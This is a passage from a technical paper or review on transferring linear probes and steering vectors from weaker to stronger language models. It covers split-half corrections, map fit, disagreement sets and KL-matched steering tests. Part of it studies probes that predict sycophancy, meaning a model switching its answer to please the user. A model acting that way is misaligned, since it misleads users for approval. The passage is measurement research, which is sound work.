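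A low cosine can come from noisy estimates, from dimensions that the map drops, or from a real difference between the models. To separate these causes, Alpman and Altun used a split-half correction, a method they credit to Spearman (1904). They divided the labelled texts into two halves and computed a direction from each half in each model. Call these w₁ and w₂ in the weak model and n₁ and n₂ in the strong one, and let Q be the Procrustes map from weak to strong. The corrected agreement is

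½ [cos(Qw₁, n₂) + cos(Qw₂, n₁)] / √(cos(w₁, w₂) · cos(n₁, n₂)).

The numerator compares directions from different halves, so the quirks of one set of texts cannot create agreement. The denominator measures how similar each model's directions are when computed from different texts. If the cosines between the models are 0.4 and the cosines within each model are 0.8, the corrected agreement is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

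They then divided the result by the highest value that a map fitted on 600 anchors would allow. A final value of 1 would mean noise and dropped dimensions explain the whole gap. The table gives the results for mean differences in their original 12 model pairs.

| Task | Cosine between halves, within a model | Agreement lost to the limited anchors | Remaining agreement between models | Retention |
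|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.97 | 10.5% | 0.63 | 99.5% |
| Unsafe prompts | 0.97 | 15.9% | 0.51 | 98.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.95 | 18.3% | 0.37 | 85.6% |
| MATH-500 | 0.78 | 30.4% | 0.21 | 94.6% |

Noise explains little of the gap for mean differences. On MATH-500, both corrections together raise the agreement from about 0.13 to 0.21, and that estimate is rough because each half contained 54 problems. In 18 further model pairs, the remaining agreement ranged from 0.23 to 0.46 across the four tasks. The models' directions therefore do differ after mapping, but the size of the difference predicts performance poorly. MATH-500 has the lowest agreement but keeps more of its AUROC than TruthfulQA.

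Noise matters far more for probes that correct for scatter. With a moderately strong scatter correction, directions computed in the same model from two halves of the same training set had cosines of only 0.08 to 0.18. Two native probes for one concept can therefore point in almost unrelated directions, so there is little reason to expect a transferred probe to match either one closely. The split-half correction is also unreliable here because it divides by these small numbers. For MATH-500, it gave a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.21.

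The correction removes only random noise. If true statements contain more common words than false ones in both halves of the data, word frequency will raise the agreement between the halves, and the correction will treat word frequency as part of the concept.

Two probes can also be equally accurate without detecting the same property. With AUROCs near 0.78, as on MATH-500, they can differ in many of their errors. One might detect how many steps a solution needs and the other how unusual its notation is. Correlating their scores among the hard problems, and separately among the easy ones, would help show whether they detect the same property.

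### Why maps that fit better can transfer worse

Map fit is the only one of the four measures that needs no concept labels, so it would be convenient if it predicted transfer. Alpman and Altun tested whether it does, using up to 20,000 anchor sentences. The table shows their results for transferred mean differences with 20,000 sentences, averaged over the four tasks. The Procrustes map includes one overall scale factor, which improves its fit without affecting the AUROC.

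| Map | Variance explained on held-out anchors | Cosine with the native mean difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 41% | 0.43 | 0.891 |
| Procrustes plus a neural correction | 56% | 0.13 | 0.877 |
| Neural network | 63% | 0.07 | 0.852 |
| Ridge regression | 65% | 0.09 | 0.871 |
| Kernel ridge regression (nonlinear) | 66% | 0.14 | 0.875 |

The map with the worst fit transferred the probes best. Alpman and Altun attribute this to the more flexible maps shrinking some directions much more than others.

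For ridge regression, the shrinkage has a simple formula. Take a direction in which the strong model's anchor hidden states have total squared variation σ². Compared with a regression without a penalty, ridge multiplies the map's coefficients along that direction by

σ² / (σ² + α),

where α is the strength of the penalty. With α = 100, a direction with σ² = 900 keeps 900/1000, or 90 percent. A direction with σ² = 25 keeps 25/125, or 20 percent. If a probe depended equally on both directions before the penalty, it would now depend 4.5 times as much on the first. In the experiments, ridge kept 88 percent along the quarter of directions with the most variation and 12 percent along the quarter with the least.

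This shrinkage barely affects the fit on the anchor texts, because 97.3 percent of their variance was in the top quarter of directions. The concepts were spread more widely, with about 20 percent of the squared length of the native TruthfulQA direction, and 40 percent for MATH-500, in the other three quarters. A map can therefore fit the anchors extremely well and still lose a good part of a concept. Procrustes avoids this because it cannot shrink one direction more than another within the space the anchors span.

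However, the gap in cosine exaggerates the damage. Alpman and Altun compared every transferred direction with the strong model's mean difference, which is a pattern. Procrustes turns a pattern into a pattern, but a ridge map used with the probe rule generally does not, so even a perfect map used this way can produce a low cosine. In the earlier example with the map diag(10, 1), the transferred probe reproduced every score exactly, yet its cosine with the correctly transferred steering vector was about 0.2.

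The AUROC is better evidence of harm than the cosine with the native direction, and ridge's AUROC is only 0.02 lower than Procrustes's. As the anchors increased from 600 to 20,000, ridge's cosine fell from 0.12 to 0.09 while its AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.87.

Another experiment by Alpman and Altun supports the view that the choice of anchors is part of the problem. They used ridge regression to predict the weak probe's score directly from the strong model's hidden states. With 600 general question-answering sentences as anchors, this method reached an average AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.878 for Procrustes. With unlabelled anchors from each task's own domain, both methods reached about 0.90. The ridge penalty probably does less damage when the anchor texts vary in the concept being probed.

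Neutral anchors can miss much of what varies in the concept texts. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained less of the variance in those texts than in neutral ones, and they did worst on truthfulness, at 13 to 26 percent. A probe can still transfer well through a map with a poor overall fit. The truthfulness probe transferred from Qwen to Gemma kept 88 percent of the native above-chance AUROC, although its map explained only 13 percent of the variance in the truthfulness texts. The fit is averaged over the whole hidden state, but the map only has to preserve one score for the probe to work.

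In their results, Procrustes performed about as well as ridge in ten of the twelve transfers. It did worse in the two transfers of sentiment probes into Gemma, where it kept 57 and 76 percent of the above-chance AUROC, while ridge kept 86 and 91 percent.

To test how well a mapping between models fits, Chen and colleagues ran text through the early layers of one model, mapped the hidden states into another, and measured how well that model's later layers predicted the next token. Going from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B this way gave a prediction loss of 3.28, which is worse than the loss of either the 2B model alone (2.52) or the 9B model alone (2.36).

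They also mapped each model's hidden states into the other's space and back. The round trip from the 2B model raised its loss by less than 1 percent. This is weaker evidence for the map than it sounds, because training explicitly penalised round-trip errors and the larger model's space has room for everything in the smaller one's. A map could pass this test by storing the 2B model's information in directions that mean something else in the 9B model. The round trip from the 9B model raised its loss by 13 percent, so some of the information it uses was lost in the smaller space.

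Map fit is still useful for catching gross mistakes, such as anchor texts paired in the wrong order. It can also track improvement within one method. For example, going from 600 to 20,000 anchors raised both the fit and the AUROC of Procrustes. But map fit cannot show that a particular concept has transferred, and it is a bad way to choose between different kinds of map.

### When the native probe is a poor standard

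If the transferred and native directions disagree, the native one may be wrong. Sadeghi and Becker compared transferred mean differences with native ones. As a baseline, they shuffled the source model's labels and recomputed the mean differences in that model. In ten of twelve cases, the real labels gave cosines between 0.53 and 0.81, clearly higher than the shuffled labels did. In the other two cases, both transfers of sentiment into Gemma, the cosines were −0.17 and −0.02, no better than with shuffled labels.

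Gemma did have a sentiment direction that resembled the transferred one, but its mean difference was a poor estimate of that direction, so the cosine alone would have wrongly suggested that the sentiment direction did not transfer. Gemma's mean difference barely detects sentiment, and most of its length is probably along directions unrelated to the concept. With some correction for scatter on both sides, the cosines rose as high as 0.50 for the direction from LLaMA and 0.64 for the one from Qwen.

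A transferred probe can also be more accurate than the native one. Alpman and Altun tested both kinds on MATH-500 in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The native mean difference had an AUROC of 0.771, while the average of probes transferred from several other models reached 0.814. With 108 test problems, the difference could be chance. But the native direction is itself an estimate from a limited set of labelled texts, so there is no reason to treat it as the true one.

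Good agreement with a good native probe has a more fundamental weakness, because testers usually train both probes on the same labelled texts, so both can learn the same shortcut. If the true statements happen to use more common words, for example, both probes may learn to detect word frequency instead of truth. The two directions will then have a high cosine and highly correlated scores, even within each class. Both will also have high AUROCs on new statements from the same source.

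Systematic errors in the labels have the same effect. If annotators marked a popular misconception as true, both probes can learn to give similar misconceptions high scores, and this will be counted as success on a test set labeled by the same annotators.

Alpman and Altun's safety probes show what such shared errors can look like. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that about 5 percent of ordinary harmless prompts would trigger the probe, then tested it on harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The transferred probe raised false alarms on 31 percent of these prompts and the native one on 27 percent. The transferred probe therefore looks fine if it is compared only with the native one. Some of these false alarms come from setting the threshold on a different kind of prompt, and similar rates do not prove that both probes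 failed on the same prompts. But the result is what one would expect if both probes partly detect alarming language.

Tsatsos found more direct evidence of this shortcut. His probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless but harmful-sounding prompts in a benchmark they had not been trained on, and he concluded that they partly detect the appearance of harm. The probes outperformed a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on the original prompt set, which pairs safe and unsafe prompts containing the same alarming words, and by 0.03 to 0.20 on the new prompts. A native probe trained on the original prompts might not reveal the problem, because it could learn the same shortcut.

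Agreement is more informative if the native probe learns from different data than the transferred probe did. A tester could build the weak model's truth probe from statements about cities and the native one from statements about translations, with labels from different annotators. A shortcut that exists in only one dataset would then lower the agreement, but one that exists in both would still go unnoticed. If the native probe learned from labels that the transferred probe produced, agreement would be almost guaranteed.

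It also helps to count shared errors. If each probe misclassifies 10 percent of the statements and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 1 percent. If both are wrong on 8 percent, their errors have a common cause. Both probes may rely on the same shortcut, or some labels may be wrong. The strong model may also mistake those false statements for true ones, with both probes correctly tracking its state. To tell these explanations apart, the tester has to check how the strong model answers those statements.

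## Does the probe read the strong model's own state or only the text?

A transferred truth probe can predict the labels and agree with a good native probe even if it depends only on features of the text that any competent model represents. Its score would then be the same whatever the strong model treated as true. Detecting what the strong model treats as true, or what it is about to do, requires a probe whose score depends on that model's own state.

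### Properties of the input and properties of the model

Whether a prompt is harmful depends only on the text, so that label can't show whether a probe reads the strong model's own state. The test needs a label that also depends on the model, and so can change while the text stays fixed, such as whether the model can recall a fact or will change its answer to please the user.

Even when the labels differ between models, a clean test also needs to give both models the same text. In one of Bakker and Louizos's safety tasks, each model wrote its own reply to a prompt, a separate model called Llama Guard classified the reply as safe or unsafe, and the probe read the activations over that reply. Because the replies differed along with the labels, a probe that merely detected unsafe text could do well.

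### Scoring the items on which the models differ

Suppose the property is whether a model can answer a question, and a tester runs 1,000 questions through both models. The models match on this property for 900 questions and differ on 100. On those 100, a correct statement about whether the weak model can answer is wrong about the strong model.

| Probe | Accuracy on the 900 matching items | Accuracy on the 100 differing items | Overall accuracy |
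|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the weak model perfectly | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Copies the weak model with 10% errors | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| Follows the strong model with 15% errors | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The perfect copy has the highest overall accuracy, although it is wrong every time the strong model differs from the weak one. In general, if the models differ on a share d of the items and a probe reads the weak model's state with accuracy q, its accuracy for the strong model is

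q(1 − d) + (1 − q)d.

When d is small, this is close to q, so overall accuracy is a poor way to detect the copying. On the disagreement set alone, the copy's accuracy is 1 − q. A score well above 50 percent there means the probe follows the strong model more than the weak one, and well below 50 percent means the reverse. AUROC works the same way. The two models have opposite labels on these items, so the AUROC for the strong model's labels is one minus the AUROC for the weak model's.

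To run the test:

1. Give both models the same texts and label each text separately for each model, according to what the model does.
2. Repeat the labelling and keep the items on which the difference persists.
3. Score the strong model's hidden states with the frozen transferred probe, and compute its AUROC or accuracy on the disagreement set alone.
4. Report how many items the set contains, how many differ in each direction, and a confidence interval.

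With 85 correct out of 100 questions on which the models disagree, the interval extends about 7 percentage points either way. At the same accuracy on only 20 such questions, it would extend about 16 points. Narrowing it to 5 points takes about 200 disagreements, which requires 2,000 questions if the models differ on a tenth of them.

Repeating the labelling matters because some differences between the models' labels arise by chance. Sadeghi and Becker labelled a question "unknown" for a model if neither its default answer nor any of five random samples was correct. A model that answers a question correctly 15 percent of the time will fail on all five samples with probability 0.85⁵, or 0.44. Counting only the samples, two models that both have this 15 percent chance would therefore get different labels on about half of such questions (2 × 0.44 × 0.56 = 0.49). No probe could predict those differences,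 and they pull its score on the disagreement set toward 50 percent.

A stronger model usually knows more, so most of the disagreement set may be questions that only the strong model can answer. If 95 of the 100 items are of this kind, a rule that always predicts "yes" is 95 percent accurate. Its AUROC is only 0.5, but AUROC estimates on this set depend heavily on the five remaining items. The topic can also reveal which model knows the answer, for example if the strong model knows more about chemistry and the weak one more about sport, so a text-only classifier is worth running on the disagreement set too.

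### Why a fitted map can produce a copy

Least squares, the basis of ridge regression, can put more weight on what the models share than on what is specific to the strong one. Suppose t measures how difficult a text is. The weak model's uncertainty about the text is w = t + e, and the strong model's is s = t + u, where e and u are unrelated to each other and to t. Suppose also that the strong model's hidden state has separate coordinates for s and t.

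The reverse map predicts w from s and t, and the best prediction is t. Once t is known, s adds only u, which is unrelated to the weak model. The transferred doubt probe therefore reads the difficulty of the text and gives no weight to the strong model's own doubt, even though the hidden state contains it.

Procrustes instead gives s and t equal weight, because it uses the covariance of w with each coordinate, and both covariances equal the variance of t. Suppose a text has t = 1 and u = −3, so that the strong model's doubt is −2. The least-squares probe gives a score of 1, which has the wrong sign, while the Procrustes probe gives (−2 + 1)/√2, or about −0.7. Least squares would also do better if the hidden state had no separate coordinate for difficulty, because s would then be the only way to predict w. Real models could resemble either case, so answering the question requires experiments.

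### Will the model change its answer to please the user?

Alpman and Altun's sycophancy experiment is the most informative. Their probes predict whether a model will switch its answer to match the user's opinion. They used four Qwen and Gemma models, with 300 prompts for training and 300 for testing. Transfer lowered the AUROC of logistic-regression probes from 0.82 to 0.62 and of mean-difference probes from 0.78 to 0.71.

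There are two possible reasons for such a drop. The strong model may switch on different prompts from the weak one, or the direction may lose information in transfer. To separate them, Alpman and Altun compared four AUROCs:

- a: the weak model's probe on its own hidden states, scored against the weak model's labels
- b: the same probe scores, scored against the strong model's labels
- c: the transferred probe on the strong model's hidden states, scored against the strong model's labels
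- d: the native probe on the same states and labels as c

The total loss is then

d − c = (d − a) + (a − b) + (b − c).

The term d − a is the difference in how predictable the two models are. It averages zero in the table below because each model is the source as often as it is the receiver, so a and d have the same average. The term a − b is the loss from label disagreement, and b − c is the direction loss.

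| Test prompts | Probe | a (and d) | b | c | Share of loss from label disagreement | Share from direction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter-bias | Mean difference | 0.913 | 0.800 | 0.798 | 98% | 2% |
| Shared counter-bias | Logistic regression | 0.907 | 0.715 | 0.527 | 51% | 49% |
| All 300 | Mean difference | 0.781 | 0.758 | 0.707 | 31% | 69% |
| All 300 | Logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.695 | 0.624 | 64% | 36% |

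On the shared counter-bias prompts, the user's opinion goes against the answer that either model would otherwise give, so both models have the chance to switch. Their labels match on 70 percent of these prompts, which sounds like more agreement than it is. Cohen's κ corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

κ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it is only 0.26, because chance alone would produce a match on about 59 percent of the prompts. Over all 300 prompts κ is 0.53, but in some of them the user already agrees with a model, so that model has nothing to switch.

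Alpman and Altun conclude that, for mean differences on the shared prompts, the drop reflects label disagreement and not a failure to transfer the direction. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because reading the strong model's own hidden states with the transferred probe was no better than guessing from the weak model. A tester who ran the weak model with its original probe and treated the result as a guess about the strong model would get 0.800 (column b), while the transferred probe got 0.798.

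A probe that followed the strong model should have scored above 0.800, making the direction loss negative, and could have approached the native probe's 0.913. A copy of the weak model would produce a loss of about zero.

This doesn't prove that the transferred probe is a copy. It may have lost some information about the weak model and gained some about the strong one, and the 95 percent interval for the direction loss runs from −0.045 to 0.043. The prompts also come from only 32 claims, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated prompts would. Measuring AUROC on the 30 percent of shared prompts where the labels differ would be a much more direct test. Still, in all four rows of the table, the weak model's own probe predicted the strong model's behaviour at least as well as the transferred probe did.

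### Does the model know the answer?

Sadeghi and Becker tested another property of the model, using 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset. Their "unknown" probe reads the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model answers, and predicts whether none of the model's six answers will be correct. Transferred probes had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.93, compared with 0.92 to 0.95 for native ones. The models agreed only moderately on which questions they could answer, with κ between 0.56 and 0.65.

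The transferred probes predicted the strong model's labels better than the weak model's labels would have. If two models have a property equally often, using the weak model's yes-or-no label as the score gives an AUROC of (1 + κ)/2 for the strong model's labels, which would be 0.78 to 0.83 here.

However, a graded score can contain much more information than a yes-or-no label. On the shared sycophancy prompts, the same formula gives 0.63, but the weak model's graded probe scores reached 0.80. An obscure subject makes a question hard for every model, so a probe that detects obscurity could do well on PopQA without following any particular model. It would help to have the comparison from column b of the sycophancy experiment, for example LLaMA's probe on LLaMA's own states, scored against Qwen's labels.

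The label also depends on how cautious the models are. They could reply "I don't know", and did so on 57 to 78 percent of the questions. These refusals made up 68 to 92 percent of the "unknown" class. The probe may therefore largely predict whether the model will decline to answer, which is a property of the model but not a pure measure of its knowledge.

Sadeghi and Becker also looked at how consistently each model repeated its wrong answers. For questions that a model never answered correctly in six tries, they called the error confident if at least four of the five samples repeated the default answer, and uncertain if at most two did. Transferred probes flagged the receiving model's uncertain errors 15 to 32 percentage points more often than its confident ones, compared with 21 to 32 points for native probes.

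This is encouraging because models differ in which errors they make confidently. For instance, 37 percent of Qwen's 83 confident errors were not confident errors for Gemma. But the differences in flag rates have no confidence intervals, and questions that make one model hesitate may also make others hesitate.

### Using a small model's reader on larger models

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) directly tested how much a transferred reader picks up about the larger model beyond the text. The reader is a version of Qwen3-1.7B trained to describe one of that model's hidden states in words. A second network rebuilds the hidden state from the description. Ridge maps let both networks be used, unchanged, on hidden states from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

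The test used about 964 paragraph breaks in reasoning texts for each larger model. At each break, the small and the larger model had read the same text but differed in how likely they were to start the next paragraph with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait". Vitenko scored the descriptions of both models' states for doubt and correlated the difference in scores with the difference in probabilities. Subtracting is meant to remove the effect that the text has on both models.

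The rank correlations across three ways of scoring doubt were 0.09 to 0.19 for the 8B model and 0.07 to 0.12 for the 30B model. Vitenko concludes that the descriptions mostly reflect the text and only a little of what is specific to the larger model.

A control that uses no words is closer to an ordinary transferred probe. It maps the larger model's hidden state into the small model's space and takes the dot product with the direction Vitenko had built to steer doubt. The correlations were higher, at 0.38 for the 8B model and 0.17 for the 30B model.

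Even these figures may overstate how well the direction follows the larger model, because both differences are taken relative to the small model. Suppose the small model's score is x and the mapped score is x/2, so the difference is −x/2. If x tracks the small model's probability of doubt better than the larger model's, this difference will correlate positively with the difference in probabilities, even though the mapped score contains nothing specific to the larger model.

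Another of Vitenko's measures avoids this problem by predicting only whether the larger model is likely to doubt. It uses the quarter of the breaks with the largest difference in each direction. For the 8B model, descriptions of its own state had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.78, compared with 0.69 to 0.75 for descriptions of the small model's state. The gain was 0.03 to 0.05 for the 8B model, depending on the scoring method, and at most about 0.02 for the 30B model. So even where the models differed most, the small model's state was nearly as useful as the larger model's own.

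Much of the loss seems to come from putting the state into words. On web and chat text, mapping the 8B model's hidden state into the small model's space and back recovered 58 percent of its variance. Predicting it from the small model's own state on the same text recovered only 44 percent, so the mapped state contained information specific to the larger model. When the information had to pass through descriptions, these figures fell to 33 and 32 percent. The 30B model showed the same pattern. A probe reads the mapped state directly, so it can retain more about the larger model than these descriptions do.

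### The correct answer and the chosen answer

The best evidence that a transferred probe can read the receiving model's own state comes from Bakker and Louizos's trivia probes. Some predict the correct option, which is a property of the input, and others predict the option the model will choose, which is a property of the model. These targets are the same when the model answers correctly and opposite when it picks the wrong one of two options.

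How often the targets differ therefore depends on the models' error rate. The table gives estimates based on the six models' average accuracy and the size of each test set.

| Dataset, two options | Average accuracy | Test questions | Questions per model where the targets differ | AUROC of transferred probes for the correct option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 95.8% | 200 | about 8 | 0.992 |
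| MMLU | 87.4% | 157 | about 20 | 0.959 |
| TruthfulQA | 68.8% | 163 | about 51 | 0.725 |

A probe that detects only the model's choice would appear to detect the correct answer very well on SciQ, but not on TruthfulQA.

Transferred probes for the chosen option kept 99 percent of the above-chance AUROC, compared with 91 percent for the correct option. If the chosen-option probes had only copied the weak model's choices, they could have scored this high only if the models chose the same option on nearly every question, including the many they got wrong on TruthfulQA. That is unlikely, since some models were more accurate than others. But a probe is least useful for detecting the chosen option, because the model outputs its choice a moment later.

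The distinction also complicates the disagreement set for truth probes, because such a probe could follow the truth, the weak model or the strong model. Suppose the weak model answers 70 percent of 1,000 two-option questions correctly, the strong model answers 95 percent correctly, and their errors are independent. If the correct option is A, perfect probes of each kind would give these answers:

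| Who is right | Questions | Probe for the truth | Copy of the weak model | Probe that follows the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 665 | A | A | A |
| Only the strong model | 285 | A | B | A |
| Only the weak model | 35 | A | A | B |
| Neither model | 15 | A | B | B |

The models differ on 320 questions, and the strong model is right on 285 of them. A probe for the truth would therefore match the strong model on 89 percent of these questions without reading its state. The strong model's choice differs from both the truth and the weak model's choice only on the 35 questions that the weak model alone gets right. With 35 questions, an accuracy of 85 percent has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

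These questions become rarer as the strong model improves, and rarer still if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. A tester can collect more of them by searching for questions that the strong model gets wrong, or use models trained to give false answers.

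## Does steering with the transferred vector change behaviour as the concept predicts?

A steering test changes the strong model's hidden states and records what the model does next, whereas every test so far has only scored those states. If a transferred truth vector has the same role in the strong model, adding it should make true answers more likely, and subtracting it should make false answers more likely.

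### How to run the test

1. Transfer the vector with the steering rule, and choose the layer and tokens at which to add it.
2. Write down which behaviour should change and how to measure it.
3. Add the vector at several strengths, and subtract it at the same strengths.
4. Measure the same behaviour with no steering, with a native vector, and with random weak-model vectors sent through the same map.
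5. Compare the vectors at an equal side effect, meaning an equal disturbance of the model on unrelated text.

Testing one steering strength is not enough, because weak steering may have no effect and strong steering can break the model. When Vitenko steered a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a strength of 1.5 worked well, but at a strength of 2 the model hit its length limit in 39 percent of runs.

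Subtracting the vector helps to separate the effect of the concept from the effect of being disturbed. Let S(a) be the change in behaviour at strength a. Then

concept part = [S(a) − S(−a)] / 2

disturbance part = [S(a) + S(−a)] / 2.

Suppose adding an "I don't know" vector raises the refusal rate by 12 percentage points, and subtracting it raises the rate by 8. The concept part is only 2 of those 12 points, and the other 10 would appear whichever way the vector pointed. This calculation requires a behaviour whose unsteered rate can both rise and fall. If the model never refuses without steering, subtracting the vector can't lower the rate.

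The native vector shows how far the behaviour can move at the chosen layer. In LLaMA, Sadeghi and Becker detected truthfulness at layer 28 of 32 with an AUROC of 0.94, but steering with the native mean difference there barely changed the model's answers. The effect at layer 10 was about 40 times as large. Someone who tried a transferred vector only at layer 28 would see it fail and might wrongly blame the transfer.

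The random vectors should start in the weak model and go through the same map as the transferred vector. A fitted map tends to send vectors toward directions along which the strong model's hidden states vary a lot, so a mapped random vector may disturb the model more than one drawn directly in the strong model. A single random vector is too few for the comparison. With 19, a transferred vector that was no better than random would have a 1 in 20 chance of having a larger effect than all of them.

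### Equal side effects

Adding a long enough vector in almost any direction changes what a model writes, so a steering vector can look effective merely because it disturbs the model more. Giving all vectors the same length does not solve this, because the length of hidden states varies between models. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker used, it was about 10 in LLaMA, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. They therefore scaled each vector to the length of the hidden state, replacing h with h + a‖h‖w, where w has length one. Even then, a = 0.1 disturbed Gemma about 100 times as much as the other two models.

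Their solution was to measure the disturbance directly, on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. For each sentence x, let p₀(v|x) be the probability that the unsteered model gives to v as the next token, and let pₛ(v|x) be the steered model's probability. The side effect is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

K = average over x of Σᵥ p₀(v|x) · ln[p₀(v|x) / pₛ(v|x)].

K is zero if steering leaves the predictions unchanged. If steering changed the probabilities of two tokens from 50 percent each to 53 and 47 percent, K would be about 0.0018. Sadeghi and Becker compared vectors at values of K between 0.0013 and 0.0028, so their steering changed the predictions only slightly.

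For small pushes, K grows with the square of the strength, while the effect on behaviour grows roughly in proportion to it. The effect is therefore roughly proportional to √K, which makes it possible to estimate the effect at a value of K that nobody tested. Suppose vector A shifts the behaviour by 0.6 at K = 0.0036, and vector B shifts it by 0.4 at K = 0.0004. A looks stronger. At a common K of 0.0016, √K is 0.04, so the estimates are

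A: 0.6 × 0.04 / 0.06 = 0.4

B: 0.4 × 0.04 / 0.02 = 0.8.

B is in fact twice as effective for the same disturbance.

Equal K on neutral sentences does not guarantee equal disturbance on the task. K also covers only the next token, and small changes can add up over a long answer. It helps to also report the harm to task performance, such as how many correct answers the model loses when steered.

### The best probe is not the best steering vector

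A tester should know how well the original direction steers in its own model before blaming the transfer for weak steering. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions within each model, from heavily scatter-corrected probes to the plain mean difference, all at the same K. For truthfulness, they measured how steering changed the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one. The best probe changed this margin only 21 to 64 percent as much as the mean difference.

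For sentiment, the researchers measured how strongly the model favoured words like "great" over words like "terrible" after a review and the phrase "Overall, the experience was". The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two did 27 to 56 percent better. That gain vanished in LLaMA and Gemma, and shrank in Qwen, when the researchers built the probe from the same short prompts they steered. Still, in all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering vectors lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did.

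Much of the gap can be explained by assuming that only the part of a push along the mean difference affects the behaviour. The strongly corrected probes had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and they disturbed neutral text less, which allowed pushes 1.3 to 1.5 times as large for the same K. For truthfulness in Qwen, this predicts 33 percent of the mean difference's effect, and the measured figure was 25 percent. In Gemma, the prediction was also 33 percent but the measured figure was 64 percent, so other parts of the push matter there.

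A transferred probe that steers badly may still detect the concept well. For a steering test, the mean difference is usually the better vector to transfer.

### How much of the steering effect survives transfer

The table shows Sadeghi and Becker's results for their twelve transfers. The last column is a control in which they sent the mean difference through the map meant for probes.

| Concept | Transfer | Probe: share of native above-chance AUROC | Mean difference: share of native steering effect | The same with the wrong rule |
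|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 61% |
| Truthfulness | LLaMA to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 30% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen to LLaMA | 83% | 54% | 39% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 21% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma to LLaMA | 91% | 62% | −13% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | −3% |
| Sentiment | LLaMA to Qwen | 89% | 93% | 85% |
| Sentiment | LLaMA to Gemma | 86% | 72% | 32% |
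| Sentiment | Qwen to LLaMA | 91% | 65% | 45% |
| Sentiment | Qwen to Gemma | 91% | 70% | 28% |
| Sentiment | Gemma to LLaMA | 91% | 70% | 5% |
| Sentiment | Gemma to Qwen | 91% | 81% | 7% |

The transferred mean difference kept 44 to 93 percent of the native effect, which was less than the probe kept in 11 of the 12 cases. This is only weak evidence that models are more alike in how a concept can be detected than in how it can be changed. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided to count 80 percent or more as strong sharing and less than 50 percent as weak sharing. By those criteria, nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive. One, truthfulness from LLaMA to Gemma, showed strong sharing for the probe and weak sharing for steering. The two transfers of sentiment into Qwen showed strong sharing for both.

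The two percentages also measure different things. With d′ instead of AUROC, the probe keeps more than the steering vector in only 9 of 12 cases. Some of the steering loss may come from the maps' poor fit on the concept texts.

The vectors in the wrong-rule column are a useful comparison because they come from the same labelled texts and have the same side effect. They steered less than the correctly transferred vectors in all twelve cases, and hardly at all when they came from Gemma, so disturbance alone does not explain why the correct transfers worked. Random vectors sent through the forward map would also be a useful control, but they are not among those listed for these transfers.

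The effects were also small in absolute terms. The native truthfulness vectors shifted the margin by 0.33 to 0.60, enough to multiply the odds of the true answer against the most likely false one by about 1.4 to 1.8. A shift of that size often leaves the model's most likely answer unchanged.

Similarity to the native vector predicted these steering results poorly. The two sentiment vectors transferred into Gemma did not resemble Gemma's own mean-difference vector, yet they had 72 and 70 percent of that vector's steering effect.

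### Uncertain answers move under almost any push

Sadeghi and Becker's experiment with factual questions shows why random vectors matter. They steered each model toward "unknown", using the average hidden state on questions the model could not answer minus the average on questions it could. This was expected to make the model say "I don't know" more often, especially where it had been giving a wrong answer that it rarely repeated when sampled again, a sign of uncertainty.

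Native vectors raised refusals on uncertain errors by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, while a random vector with the same side effect raised them by only 7, 9 and 1 points. This comparison is evidence that the native vector tracks "unknown". Native vectors also raised refusals on confident errors by only 5, 4 and 2 points, but the difference between uncertain and confident errors is not evidence of this, because a random vector also moved uncertain errors more than confident ones at every strength. An answer that was only slightly preferred over its alternatives is easy to change, whichever vector is added.

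This comparison changes how effective the transferred vectors appear. The last column below subtracts the random vector's effect from the effects of the transferred and native vectors before taking their ratio.

| Transfer | Random vector | Transferred vector | Native vector | Share of native effect | Share after subtracting the random effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA to Qwen | 9 points | 12.0 | 30.1 | 40% | 14% |
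| Gemma to Qwen | 9 | 23.9 | 30.1 | 79% | 71% |
| Qwen to LLaMA | 7 | 13.2 | 44.4 | 30% | 17% |
| Gemma to LLaMA | 7 | 14.4 | 44.4 | 32% | 20% |
| LLaMA to Gemma | 1 | 10.4 | 18.3 | 57% | 54% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 1 | 7.3 | 18.3 | 40% | 36% |

The transfer from LLaMA to Qwen is hard to call a partial success, because a random vector had a similar effect. Qwen had 123 uncertain errors, so the gap between 12 and 9 points is about four questions. The last column is approximate because it uses only one random vector per model, and that vector did not pass through a map.

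Sadeghi and Becker used only positive strengths, but subtracting the vector would have been especially informative for the transfer from Qwen to Gemma. The transferred vector raised refusals by 7 points even though it pointed partly the opposite way from Gemma's own vector, with a cosine of −0.36. It may have captured a part of Gemma's "unknown" direction that the native mean difference obscures, or it may have disturbed the model in a way that one random vector did not. If subtracting it had lowered refusals, the second explanation would be much less likely.

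Steering toward "unknown" also corrected some wrong answers, but it did so more often than a random vector only in LLaMA. The comparison covers questions where the default answer was wrong but at least one sampled answer was correct. Steering corrected 11 percent of these in LLaMA and 3 percent in each of the other models, while the random vector corrected 6 percent in LLaMA, 6 percent in Qwen and 9 percent in Gemma.

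### From 1.7 billion parameters to 235 billion

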